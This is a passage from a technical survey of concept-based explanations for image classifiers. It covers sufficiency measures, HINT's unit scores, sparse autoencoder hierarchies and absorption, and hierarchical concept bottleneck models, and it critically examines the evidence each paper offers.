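To measure a concept's probability of sufficiency, the analyst takes inputs that have neither the concept nor the prediction, adds the concept, and records how often the prediction appears. The stethoscope example has 80 people with no coat whom the network does not label as doctors. Adding a coat does not change the label of any of them, so the coat's probability of sufficiency is 0.

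| Concept and network | Sufficiency score | Average causal effect | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab coat, stethoscope network | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Stethoscope, same network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, either-or network | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the inputs that lack A and have an output of 0 are exactly those that also lack B. Adding A to them always changes the output to 1. The average causal effect does not show this because it also includes the inputs with B, where adding A changes the output to 0.

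A flat causal measure can thus detect that the network relies on A, even if B is not on the list of concepts. The tree also shows that B determines the direction of A's effect.

The probability of sufficiency counts only changes that cross the decision boundary. If adding a concept lowered every "young" probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the average effect would be −0.3, but no prediction would change from young to old, so the probability of sufficiency would be 0. It is therefore best to report both measures.

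Papers also define necessity and sufficiency differently. Rountree and colleagues train concept vectors on top of an existing network. Their "necessity" criterion penalises the model if the output changes when a vector for a concept's presence replaces the vector of an absent concept, whereas a high probability of sufficiency requires such a change. Their "sufficiency" criterion requires the separate contributions of the concepts that are present to add up to the correct output. A model can meet both criteria without having concepts that are necessary or sufficient in the senses used above.

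### Changing faces in CelebA

Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated their approach on classifiers of celebrity portraits from CelebA. They used a causal model to determine which other concepts would change along with the chosen one, edited the portrait to match with StarGAN, and ran the classifier on the result. For a group of people, the probability of sufficiency is the average over their portraits.

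Adding grey hair was enough to change the classification from young to old in 31.8% of cases. Adding glasses was enough in only 0.2%, and removing make-up almost never was. Changing the person from young to old changed the prediction in 97.2% of cases, which is reassuring about both the editing and the classifier. Grey hair changed the classification most often for men with glasses (81.4%), but the test set included only 43 of them.

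Some results for the attractiveness classifier are harder to believe. Adding stubble to portraits of young women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive changed the label to "attractive" in 13.9% of cases. The stubble itself may have caused the change, but StarGAN may also have smoothed the skin or otherwise altered the face. Running the portraits through StarGAN with every concept unchanged, and counting how many labels still changed, would help to distinguish these explanations.

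The framework assumes that everything in a portrait outside the list of concepts is independent of the listed concepts. The demonstration does not meet this assumption, because it passes the whole original portrait to StarGAN, including the old values of the concepts. Bjøru and colleagues rely on StarGAN to replace these values completely and checked this only by looking at the generated images. They note that the portraits with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to some of the changes from young to old. They offer the demonstration as a proof of concept and do not test it on a classifier with known answers.

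### How much depends on the causal model

Some of the probabilities depend as much on the causal model as on the classifier. For example, the classifier called the young woman old only if she also had grey hair or glasses, so the earlier figure of 0.121 is the causal model's estimate of how likely she would be to have either if she were older.

That estimate comes from a population of celebrities. In the causal model, about 77% of people would never have grey hair, regardless of age and sex. Under the paper's distribution, a young man without grey hair would have about a 22% chance of having it if he were old, and a young woman about 7%. With a more typical population, the probability for this woman could be several times higher, even though the classifier and its response to each version of her portrait would be the same. An auditor interested only in the classifier would learn more from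 the separate predictions for each combination of hair and glasses than from their weighted average.

Even for a fixed population, data and a causal graph don't determine how a particular person would respond to a change. If 20% of old people and 5% of young people have grey hair, these figures alone don't show whether the young people with grey hair would still have it if they were old. Bjøru and colleagues therefore also calculate the range of answers across all sets of equations that fit the data and the graph. For the woman above, the range was 0.121 to 0.138. For the effect of make-up on young women whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, it was 0.401 to 0.442.

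These ranges are narrow, but they cover only uncertainty about the equations, assuming that the arrows in the graph are right and that StarGAN changes nothing else. The researchers also warn that the range can be much wider for people with unusual combinations of concepts. In extreme cases it runs from 0 to 1, and two causal models that fit the data equally well can then lead to opposite explanations of the same prediction.

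## General and specific concepts inside trained networks

A decision tree only imitates a network's outputs, so researchers have to look at the network's activations to find out whether it has formed general concepts such as "animal". Classifiers trained on ImageNet are a good test because they learn to choose among specific classes, such as husky and Persian cat, without labels indicating that both are animals. WordNet, a database of relations between English words, places both under "animal". In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) used it to look for units that detect the general concepts as well as the specific ones.

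### From regions to units

HINT (Hierarchical Neuron Concept Explainer) works in three steps:

1. **Find the regions.** For a photograph of a husky, HINT calculates the gradient of the husky score at each position in a convolutional layer and keeps the positions where it is large, at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest count as background.
2. **Train the classifiers.** For each concept in the taxonomy, a linear classifier learns to separate the concept's regions from those of other concepts and from background.
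3. **Score the units.** Each unit gets a score for how much it contributes to each classifier.

HINT finds the regions for "animal" from the scores for husky, Persian cat and the other animal classes, because the network has no "animal" output whose gradient it could use. HINT uses WordNet to group the classes.

The third step uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. As in Shapley R² and ConceptSHAP, a unit's share is what it adds, averaged over all orders in which the units can join. Suppose that at a position showing a dog, the "animal" classifier's confidence is 0.5 without units A and B, 0.7 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone and 0.9 with both:

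| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B, then A | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

B is useless alone but gets some credit because it helps A. The two shares add up to 0.4, the total gain in confidence.

A layer with 512 units has far too many orders to try, so HINT draws M random sets S of other units. It replaces the activations of all units outside the set with random values, retrains the classifier, and compares its confidence L with and without unit d:

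φ(d) = average over positions r of |(1/M) Σ [L(r; S with d) − L(r; S)]|.

The absolute-value bars mean that HINT ignores whether a unit raises or lowers the confidence at a position. Without them, the score of a useful unit that raises confidence on animals and lowers it on background could average out to zero. But with them, the scores no longer add up to the total gain when some units raise the confidence and others lower it, although Wang and colleagues list this additivity among the method's advantages.

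It also makes some results hard to interpret. In VGG19, an older image network, unit 199 had a high score for both "bird" and "car", and the researchers conclude that it can detect both. But their activation maps show it responding to birds' heads and switching off on car wheels. It may be a bird unit whose inactivity helps the classifier recognise cars.

### A unit shared by dogs and animals

In a late layer of VGG19, unit 445 had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and was among the top ten for "canine". Other units were shared between concepts at the same level. For example, units 322 and 347 contributed to both "reptile" and "bird".

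General concepts also became easier to detect in later layers. Wang and colleagues report that the F1 score of the "mammal" classifier rose from 0.04 at an early layer to 0.11, 0.46, 0.66 and finally about 0.8. At the last of these layers, the classifier marked 76.4% of the relevant region in photographs of mammals, but only 8.8% in photographs of people, whom the taxonomy lists separately, and 3.6% in photographs of plants.

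Wang and colleagues conclude that networks trained only on specific labels automatically embed hierarchical concepts in their units. "Mammal" can clearly be decoded, but unit 445 is weaker evidence for a general concept than it seems. Every dog is also a carnivore, a mammal and an animal, so a unit that responds only to dogs helps classifiers for all of these concepts. If 40 of 100 animal photographs show dogs, and another 100 photographs show no animals, the rule "animal if the dog unit is active" is right 70% of the time. This concern is realistic because more than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds.

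A linear classifier can also build a general concept from specific ones. If a layer had three units, one each for dogs, cats and fish, adding up their activations would detect animals perfectly. All three units would get a good Shapley value for "animal", but nothing in the layer would represent what the species have in common. One useful control would be to train classifiers for arbitrary groups, such as huskies, toasters and orchids. If they did almost as well as the "mammal" classifier, its success would be little evidence that the network had learned a taxonomy. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

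### Locating birds with a tenth of the units

To check that the chosen units matter, Wang and colleagues trained "animal" classifiers on only the highest-scoring units and used them to locate birds in photographs of 200 species. A result counted as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by more than half of their combined area. The table compares the chosen units with the same number of randomly selected ones:

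| Share of units | VGG16, chosen / random | ResNet50, chosen / random | Inception v3, chosen / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% / 56.2% | 60.2% / 4.7% | 49.0% / 14.2% |
| 20% | 65.2% / 58.4% | 67.1% / 35.9% | 55.8% / 34.2% |
| 40% | 61.3% / 60.5% | 77.3% / 68.6% | 52.8% / 48.1% |
| 80% | 64.8% / 61.5% | 80.2% / 76.5% | 56.2% / 53.0% |

The scores clearly identify informative units in ResNet50 and Inception v3. In VGG16, a random tenth of the units did nearly as well as those chosen by score, so the information seems to be spread across many units. The results are also good in absolute terms. The best specialised method reached 73.7% with ResNet50 after further training on the bird photographs, which HINT did not need.

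But every photograph in this dataset shows a bird, so a classifier that marks any prominent object would also do well. A second test used photographs of many kinds of object. It had separate classifiers, each using 20 units, for "whole" (WordNet's term for any complete object), "person", "animal" and "bird". Units chosen by Shapley value located the objects better than units chosen at random or by the size of their classifier weights.

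Both tests, like the Shapley values, measure how well the units detect a concept. Wang and colleagues did not switch off unit 445 to see whether the network still recognised huskies.

### Features without concept labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid one weakness of HINT because nobody tells them which concepts to look for. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

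f = σ(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b.

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. In the standard TopK version, σ keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has its own direction in the activations, so x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active features, plus b. To find out what a feature represents, analysts usually look at the images that activate it most.

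Larger SAEs often split a general concept among several specific features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses corgis and greyhounds, which are both dogs, as its motivating example. An ordinary SAE's unordered list of features does not show this relation.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues recover such relations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), using a method from *CFM* (2026). Feature p becomes a parent of feature c if the images where p is also active account for about 90% or more of c's total activation. Suppose a "tennis racket" feature is active on only three photographs, with activations of 6, 3.5 and 0.5, and "tennis" is active on the first two. Those two account for 9.5/10 = 95% of the total, so "tennis" becomes a parent of "tennis racket".

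This rule can produce false parents. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that a feature active on almost every input will seem to be the parent of many unrelated features. Grandien and colleagues therefore remove any feature with more than about 300 children, along with very small groups. A feature can have several parents, so the links form a network rather than a strict tree.

The links are also looser than those in a taxonomy. For example, a tennis racket is an aspect of tennis rather than a kind of tennis. In one hierarchy the researchers show, "chickens" is under "birds", and eggs, hens and roosters are under "chickens".

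### Requirements for a meaningful hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements and a score for each:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Features are interpretable | Average similarity of the images that activate a feature |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Average similarity between the children's typical images |
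| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's images on which the parent is active |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of images with both active on which this is true |
| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images with at least one active child |
| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, on images with an active child |

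The first score also measures specificity, since photographs of tennis rackets should resemble one another more than photographs of tennis in general. To check this, the researchers applied the score to ImageNet's taxonomy, using the class labels as if they were activations. It rated the child category as more specific than its parent in 94% of links, so the measure works well on ordinary categories. This check could not test the last four requirements, which concern how features behave on particular images.

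For most SAEs, the fourth score is high by construction, because the researchers only link a parent to a child if the parent is nearly always active when the child is. The score is therefore not independent evidence that the hierarchy is real.

### Absorption

The fourth requirement rules out absorption, in which a specific feature takes over the role of a general one, leaving the general one inactive. Suppose the activations for a photograph of a tennis racket are t + r, where t is a direction for tennis and r is one for rackets. An SAE could represent the photograph with two active features, "tennis" and "tennis racket". But if the direction of "tennis racket" is t + r, that feature alone reconstructs the activations perfectly. "Tennis" can then stay at zero, so another feature can be active instead.

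An analyst who relied on the "tennis" feature would then miss the photographs with rackets. The network's activations still contain t, so absorption is a fault of the SAE, not of the network. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied absorption in a language model, using features for the first letter of a word. It found more absorption in SAEs that have more features and in SAEs that allow fewer features to be active at once.

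Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent's activation falls as the child's rises. If the racket feature's direction is r + 0.5t and the photograph contains one unit of t, a racket activation of 0.4 leaves 0.8 for "tennis", and an activation of 1.2 leaves only 0.4. The last requirement in the table is meant to detect this.

The pressure to use few features can also silence the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the case where a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. For k active children, they calculate that using only the parent is cheaper if the penalty λ for each active feature exceeds

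λ_c = α²k / (k − 1),

where α measures how far each child differs from the shared direction. The formula follows if using the children costs kλ and using only the parent costs λ plus an error of kα². For a bowl with an apple, a banana and a pear, and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.375. Above it, the SAE does better to record just "fruit". Zhang and colleagues also compare real WordNet families with randomly assembled siblings, the kind of control that HINT lacks.

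### Six kinds of SAE

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on activations from three models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images. None of these models is a classifier trained only on specific labels. CLIP's captions can contain general words such as "animal", so finding a general feature in CLIP does not show that the feature emerged from training on specific labels.

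The SAEs had about 6,100 features each, with 64 active at a time in most cases. TopK has no hierarchical constraint. The two Matryoshka types must also rebuild the activations at several nested levels, which differ in the number of available features (ArchMSAE) or active features (ActMSAE). EWG-SAE applies different sparsity penalties to different groups of features, and MP-SAE selects features one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over. Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE has a fixed hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each.

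These are some of the results for CLIP:

| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper | Image similarity (chance: about 0.4) | Overlap between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| ArchMSAE | 1,012 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| ActMSAE | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | near chance | 0.00 |
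| MP-SAE | none | – | – | – |

Overlap is the number of images that activate both siblings, divided by the number that activate at least one.

The plain TopK SAE did well on the structural requirements, since children were usually more specific than their parents and related to their siblings. But parents were often weaker than their children, parent and child activations were poorly correlated, and an active parent often had no active child.

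ActMSAE was the only type with a substantial third level, and its parents had an active child much more often. But some of this depth may come from near-duplicate features, since about 1,700 of them shared more than half of their images with their closest sibling. Specificity also rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all below that.

H-SAE shows that a built-in hierarchy need not be meaningful. Its parents and children were active together, as the design requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many represented no recognisable concept. MP-SAE had a similar problem when the researchers linked its features by the similarity of their activation patterns, which produced a hierarchy of 504 features. The child was more specific in only 3% of links, and the parent was active on only 12% of the child's images.

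Soft absorption occurred in every type the researchers could assess. The average correlation between parents and children was positive, but the correlation was negative in many groups in each SAE. Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE features can form meaningful but mostly shallow hierarchies, and that absorption makes their behaviour inconsistent. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

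Their examples also show that meaningful-looking groups can easily arise for other reasons. Angels appear among the birds, probably because they have wings. Swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards all fall under "pool", which the researchers attribute to CLIP's training on captions, where the three share a word.

The trends were similar for all three models, which the researchers take as a sign that the difficulties come from how SAEs are trained. This seems plausible, although most of the hierarchies also depend on the same rule for drawing links. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* likewise warns that a different SAE design may reveal new concepts or hide previously visible ones. A missing "animal" feature is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks that concept.

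*From Atoms to Trees* (2026) has a more optimistic result. It trains several SAEs together with the links between their features and reports consistently meaningful hierarchies in language models. Grandien and colleagues did not include this design in their comparison. Its training explicitly rewards agreement between parent and child features, so some of that agreement comes from the method, not the language model.

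### Detecting "animal" and using it

HINT can show that "animal" is decodable from a network's activations, but its classifiers, rather than the network, may have assembled the concept. An SAE feature for "birds" is somewhat better evidence that the network has a general concept, because the SAE learned the feature without labels showing which species belong together.

Neither result shows that a network uses the general concept to reach a decision. HINT's gradients show only that certain positions affect the score for a specific class such as husky. For CLIP and DINOv2, the SAE study analyses the final description of each image, so there is no later decision for a feature to influence.

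Even removing a general concept such as "animal" from the activations and running the rest of the network, as in amnesic probing, can mislead. In the layer with separate units for dogs, cats and fish, a dog has the activations (1, 0, 0). The "animal" direction weights all three units equally, and removing it leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). If the dog score is the activation of the dog unit, it falls from 1 to 2/3, even though the network has no general concept of an animal.

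A better test would leave some species out. An analyst could find the direction that separates dogs and cats from objects, take a step along it, and check whether the scores for fish also rise relative to those for objects. In the three-unit layer, the fish scores would not change, because the direction involves only the dog and cat units. If the fish scores did rise, the network would be using something the species share, though it might be as simple as having eyes.

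## Classifiers built on a hierarchy of concepts

HINT and the SAE studies look for a hierarchy in a trained network. Other researchers build the hierarchy into a new classifier and train it to predict classes through the concepts. The explanations describe this new classifier and don't show why an existing network makes its decisions.

Papers on these models claim up to three benefits from the hierarchy: better accuracy, more coherent concepts and more faithful explanations. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a model that always reports "animal" along with "dog" is coherent, but its explanations are not faithful if it recognises dogs by the grass around them.

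### Concept bottlenecks and concept embeddings

A concept bottleneck model predicts a value for each concept, then predicts the class from those values alone, usually with a weighted sum. Suppose the doctor score is 2 × coat + 3 × stethoscope, and the model gives "coat" a value of 0.2 for someone who is clearly wearing one. A user can correct the value to 1, which raises the score by 1.6. Researchers call this correction an intervention. It changes a number inside the model, whereas CaCE requires a change to the photograph.

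A single number per concept often holds too little information to predict the class well. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, start from an earlier solution, the concept embedding model (CEM). It gives each concept two lists of numbers, called embeddings: ĉ⁺ for when the concept is present and ĉ⁻ for when it is absent. The model also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

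ĉ = p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻.

The class prediction is a weighted sum of these mixtures. To correct a concept, the user replaces its mixture with ĉ⁺ or ĉ⁻.

In one of their tests, each picture shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the model has to predict their sum. The only labelled concepts are whether the first digit is above 3 and whether the second is. A model that knew only these two facts could get at most 13 of the 49 possible pairs right, or 27%. The concept bottleneck model reached 23% and the CEM 92%, so the CEM's embeddings must contain much more information about the digits than the two concepts do.

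*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) defines leakage as information about the class or other concepts that a concept's representation contains beyond the concept's meaning. By this definition, most of the CEM's accuracy on the digits comes from leakage. An explanation that lists only "first digit above 3" and "second digit above 3" leaves out most of what determined the answer.

### Splitting a concept without new labels

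Hill and colleagues make use of this extra information. Their method, Concept Splitting, looks for more specific concepts inside the embeddings of a general one:

1. Train a CEM on the general concepts, run it on the training images and store the embeddings of the concept to split.
2. Separate the images for which the CEM predicts that the concept is present from those for which it predicts that it is absent.
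3. Train an SAE on each group.
4. Treat each SAE feature as a possible sub-concept. Images that activate the feature get the label "yes", and the others get "no".

For the concept "first digit above 3", the first group can yield the digits 4, 5 and 6, which Hill and colleagues call positive sub-concepts. The second group can yield the digits 0 to 3, which they call negative sub-concepts.

These steps need no new labels, but choosing among the results is harder because each SAE has 12,288 features. For five of their six datasets, Hill and colleagues selected features using labels for specific concepts that the CEM had never seen. They matched each concept to the feature that fitted it best and discarded the rest. Without such labels, a user would have to look at the images that activate each feature and decide what they have in common.

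Hill and colleagues' final models predicted the chosen sub-concepts well, with average ROC-AUCs ranging from 0.85 for birds to 0.93 for digits. ROC-AUC is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than an image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The same architecture trained without the sub-concept labels scored between 0.73 and 0.88, so the labels from Concept Splitting helped.

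The researchers also tried replacing the SAEs with clustering, which puts each image in exactly one group. That suits digits but not a kitchen that contains both apples and pears. Clustering did better than SAEs on birds (0.90 against 0.85) and slightly worse on kitchens.

### From sub-concepts to a class

The final model is a Hierarchical Concept Embedding Model (HiCEM). It first computes a preliminary embedding for the general concept, the parent, and derives from it an embedding and a probability for each sub-concept, or child. The parent's positive embedding is the sum of the positive children's embeddings, each multiplied by its probability:

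ĉ⁺ = p₁ĉ₁ + p₂ĉ₂ + … + pₙĉₙ.

The parent's own probability also depends on the children. If p⁺ is the highest probability among the positive children and p⁻ the highest among the negative ones, then

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

The model uses a smooth approximation of the maximum so that it can be trained by gradients. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the first digit is a 6, and 0.2 to the most likely digit from 0 to 3. The probability of "above 3" is then ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. The final weighted sum receives only the parents' mixtures, so "6" can affect the class only through "above 3".

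The formula assumes that the parent is present only if at least one of its listed positive children is. That holds for digits if all seven are on the list. But if the list for "fruit" left out pineapple, a picture with only a pineapple could get too low a probability for "fruit".

### Correcting concepts by hand

A HiCEM user can correct both parent and child concepts. Rejecting a child sets its probability to 0. Confirming a child sets its probability to 1, sets its siblings to 0 and marks the parent as present. This makes sense for digits, but in a picture of a fruit salad, confirming the apple would set the pear's probability to 0 even though both are present.

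Hill and colleagues simulated these corrections by replacing the model's predictions with known labels. Correcting sub-concepts usually raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or lowered it very slightly. Accuracy rose more in the HiCEM than in a CEM with the same sub-concepts but no hierarchy, both on birds and on PseudoKitchens, a set of computer-generated kitchens in which the model has to name the recipe. On birds, the HiCEM started five percentage points lower, which may explain some of its larger gain. Correcting the general concepts worked equally well in both kinds of model.

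No people corrected concepts in these experiments. In the paper's human study, 20 participants, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, judged sub-concepts found in ImageNet and named automatically with CLIP. They accepted 60.6% of the names as examples of the parent concept and considered another 7.3% the same as the parent. For random words, the two figures total 4.0%. Participants also agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random images.

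Random images are an easy comparison because hardly any image from a collection of 1,000 classes will show a ship. A harder test would use images of other vehicles, to check whether the sub-concept is more specific than its parent. Participants also rejected 38.7% of the images the method had labelled, so a user who relied on these names would often be misled. Hill and colleagues leave open whether more concepts to correct would help users or overload them.

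The models in the other papers have similar correction tools, and the evidence for them is also limited. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a user corrects the general category and the model then chooses only among classes in that category. The demonstration is qualitative, and the paper doesn't measure how often such corrections help.

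### Adding a third level

A HiCEM has only two levels of concepts. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extends the approach to trees of any depth and tests it with three levels, such as fruit, apple and red apple. It replaces the ordinary SAE with a hierarchical one inspired by Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE, in which a feature for a red apple can be active only if its parent feature is active.

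Grandien and colleagues found that the children in an H-SAE were almost never more specific than their parents, so it is important to check the third level against labels. Hill and colleagues could do this on only one dataset, a new version of the kitchens with different varieties of apples, potatoes and peppers. They matched most of the varieties to a feature. The average ROC-AUC was 0.79 for varieties and 0.80 for ingredients, so the extra level was about as accurate as the one above it. They again used labels to select the features, and counted a feature only if it reached 0.7 on the training images.

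The third level did not make the class predictions noticeably better or worse. Accuracy on the new kitchens was 0.58, compared with 0.57 for a HiCEM and 0.59 for a CEM. But correcting some of the discovered concepts lowered accuracy, especially on the kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. If "red apple" stands for something like "apple in bright light", setting it to the correct value for red apples gives the model false information.

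### Does a hierarchy improve accuracy?

To answer this, one has to compare a hierarchical model with a flat one that has the same concepts. Hill and colleagues did so by giving a CEM the general concepts and the discovered sub-concepts side by side:

| Dataset | CEM, general concepts only | CEM, all concepts side by side | HiCEM, all concepts in a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
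| Coloured shapes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Birds | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Animals | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Kitchens | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The hierarchy did not improve accuracy on any of the five datasets and clearly lowered it on birds. The flat CEM predicted the sub-concepts just as well. The paper claims only that users can get more detailed explanations with at most a small loss of accuracy, and the table supports this.

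HIL-CBM, a model by Xie and colleagues, predicts both a general category, such as "dog", and a specific class, such as "Tibetan mastiff". Each level has its own classifier and its own concepts, which GPT-4 suggested or the researchers took from earlier work. CLIP provides the training signal for the concepts, so nobody has to label them.

HIL-CBM was 75.35% accurate on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and 75.54% on ImageNet. LF-CBM, a flat model, reached 74.31% and 71.95%. To test whether HIL-CBM did better only because it had more concepts, Xie and colleagues gave LF-CBM as many concepts as both levels of HIL-CBM combined. This raised LF-CBM's accuracy by only 0.08 points on CUB and 0.14 on ImageNet, so they conclude that the hierarchy explains HIL-CBM's higher accuracy.

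Their other results point to a different cause. HIL-CBM's training includes two additional terms. The visual term encourages the two sets of concepts to depend on the same parts of an image, and the semantic term penalises mismatched predictions, such as "cat" together with "golden retriever". The researchers also trained versions without these terms:

| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 74.31% | 71.95% |
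| LF-CBM with as many concepts as HIL-CBM | 74.39% | 72.09% |
| Two levels, neither term | 73.90% | 72.03% |
| Two levels, visual term only | 74.80% | 72.74% |
| Two levels, semantic term only | 74.75% | 74.90% |
| Full HIL-CBM | 75.35% | 75.54% |

A second level of classifiers improved accuracy only when the two levels were trained together, and the gain was largest with the semantic term on ImageNet. The taxonomy may well help there, because the term gives the specific classifier information about which classes belong together. But if the paper's formulas are complete, the second stage of training, which introduces the semantic term, also drops a penalty that had kept the classifiers' weights small. Dropping the penalty could by itself raise accuracy, and a flat model might benefit just as much from a second stage without it.

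The lead is also smaller against stronger competitors. SALF-CBM, a flat model that also shows where each concept appears in the image, reached 74.35% on CUB and 75.32% on ImageNet. On CUB, the same underlying image network with a simple sparse classifier and no concepts reached 75.96%.

### Coherent concepts

Coherence is a separate goal. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as hierarchical consistency, the share of active specific concepts whose parent is also active:

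consistency = 1 − (active children with an inactive parent) / (all active children).

If a model detects specific concepts such as "school" 100 times, and the parent concept, such as "building", is also active in 84 of those cases, the model's consistency is 0.84.

Their model, HypCBM, uses a version of CLIP that places images and concepts in hyperbolic space. The room in this curved space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and images that show the concept should lie inside it. General concepts are closer to the centre and have wider cones. With the paper's settings, the half-angle of the cone is

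ω = arcsin(0.253 / r),

where r measures how far the concept is from the centre. It is about 30 degrees for r = 0.5 and 15 degrees for r = 1. If φ is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image, the concept's activation is

a = max(0, η − φ/ω).

Lower values of η make the model stricter. Suppose an image has φ/ω = 1.3 for "building" and 1.1 for "school". With η = 1.5, both concepts are active. With η = 1.2, only "school" is active, which is inconsistent.

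The table compares HypCBM with a flat model that has about the same number of active concepts. SUN397 is a collection of scene photographs.

| η | SUN397, flat | SUN397, HypCBM | ImageNet, flat | ImageNet, HypCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (loosest) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 (strictest) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

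HypCBM is more consistent throughout, but at the strictest setting on SUN397, 83% of its active children have an inactive parent. Its activations would be "hierarchically consistent by construction", as Uyterlinde and colleagues call them, only if each child's cone, scaled by η, lay entirely inside its parent's. The trained model evidently doesn't meet this condition.

The two models in the table also use different versions of CLIP. In a further test where both used the same hyperbolic version, replacing the usual similarity measure with cones nearly doubled consistency at every setting, so the cones themselves seem to help. Part of the effect could still come from general concepts being active more often. If "building" were active on 80% of images at random, consistency for "school" would be about 0.8. Pairing each child with a randomly chosen concept that is active as often as its parent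 would give a better baseline.

HypCBM was also more accurate than the flat model with the same version of CLIP, mainly when both could use only a few concepts. With 10 concepts, HypCBM's accuracy on ImageNet was 34.6%, compared with 15.5% for the flat model. Without a limit, HypCBM reached 58.1% and the flat model 57.9%.

The cones let a user switch off a whole branch, so rejecting "animal" also removes "dog". In simulated corrections of wrong predictions, this produced the right class for 19% more images than the flat model did. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that such hierarchies suit birds less well, because species differ in details like a spotted wing, which don't fall under any broader concept in the list.

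Another way to get coherent concepts is to allow only those that lie on one path through a taxonomy. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) do this in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* and report better concept precision and recall than existing methods. Precision and recall are stronger evidence than consistency, because a model that describes a cat as "vehicle, car" is consistent but wrong. Their guarantee of finding the right concepts assumes that the true concepts form a single path, so it does not cover a photograph of a cat in a car.

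### A tree of decisions

Wang and Paschke use a hierarchy to limit how many concepts can influence a prediction. Their Concept Flow Model (CFM) groups similar classes into a tree. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the first node separates animals from vehicles, and later nodes separate kinds of animals. Each node has its own concepts and calculates a probability for each branch from CLIP's similarity scores for those concepts. Apart from a learned correction factor, a class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. If a photograph gets 0.95 for "animal", 0.9 for "domesticated" and 0.8 for "cat", the product is 0.68.

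Suppose there are R concepts, divided equally among m nodes, so that each node has R/m. In a balanced tree where every node has b branches, a path passes through about log_b m nodes. The number of concepts behind one class's probability is then about

(R/m) × log_b m,

compared with up to R in a flat model. Take 16 classes in a balanced tree with two branches per node. It has 15 nodes, and each path passes through four of them. With 150 concepts, each node has 10, so a prediction uses 40 instead of 150. (The formula gives 39, because log₂ 15 is slightly below 4.)

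The saving depends on the tree's shape. If each of the 15 nodes split off one class, the average path would use 84 concepts and the longest would use all 150. Wang and Paschke also assume that each node's few concepts are enough to separate its branches. If those concepts aren't enough, the model uses fewer concepts but makes more mistakes. In their experiments with a fixed number of concepts, deeper trees were less accurate.

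The calculation counts only the concepts on the path to the predicted class, but concepts elsewhere can still affect which class wins. If "animal" gets 0.45 and "vehicle" 0.55, "cat" may reach 0.36. That is enough to beat "truck" if "truck" and "car" each get half of the vehicle share (0.275), but not if "truck" gets 90% of it (0.495).

On TinyImageNet, with its 200 classes, a CFM used an average of 92 of 400 concepts per class and reached 70.79% accuracy. Two flat models used over 360 concepts and reached 69.86% and 71.07%. For CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke report an average of 6.9 out of 60 concepts. This is hard to reconcile with counting the concepts along the path to each class. Each of the four nodes has at least two of the ten classes below it, so each concept would count for at least two classes, and the average would be at least 12 if all the concepts carried weight.

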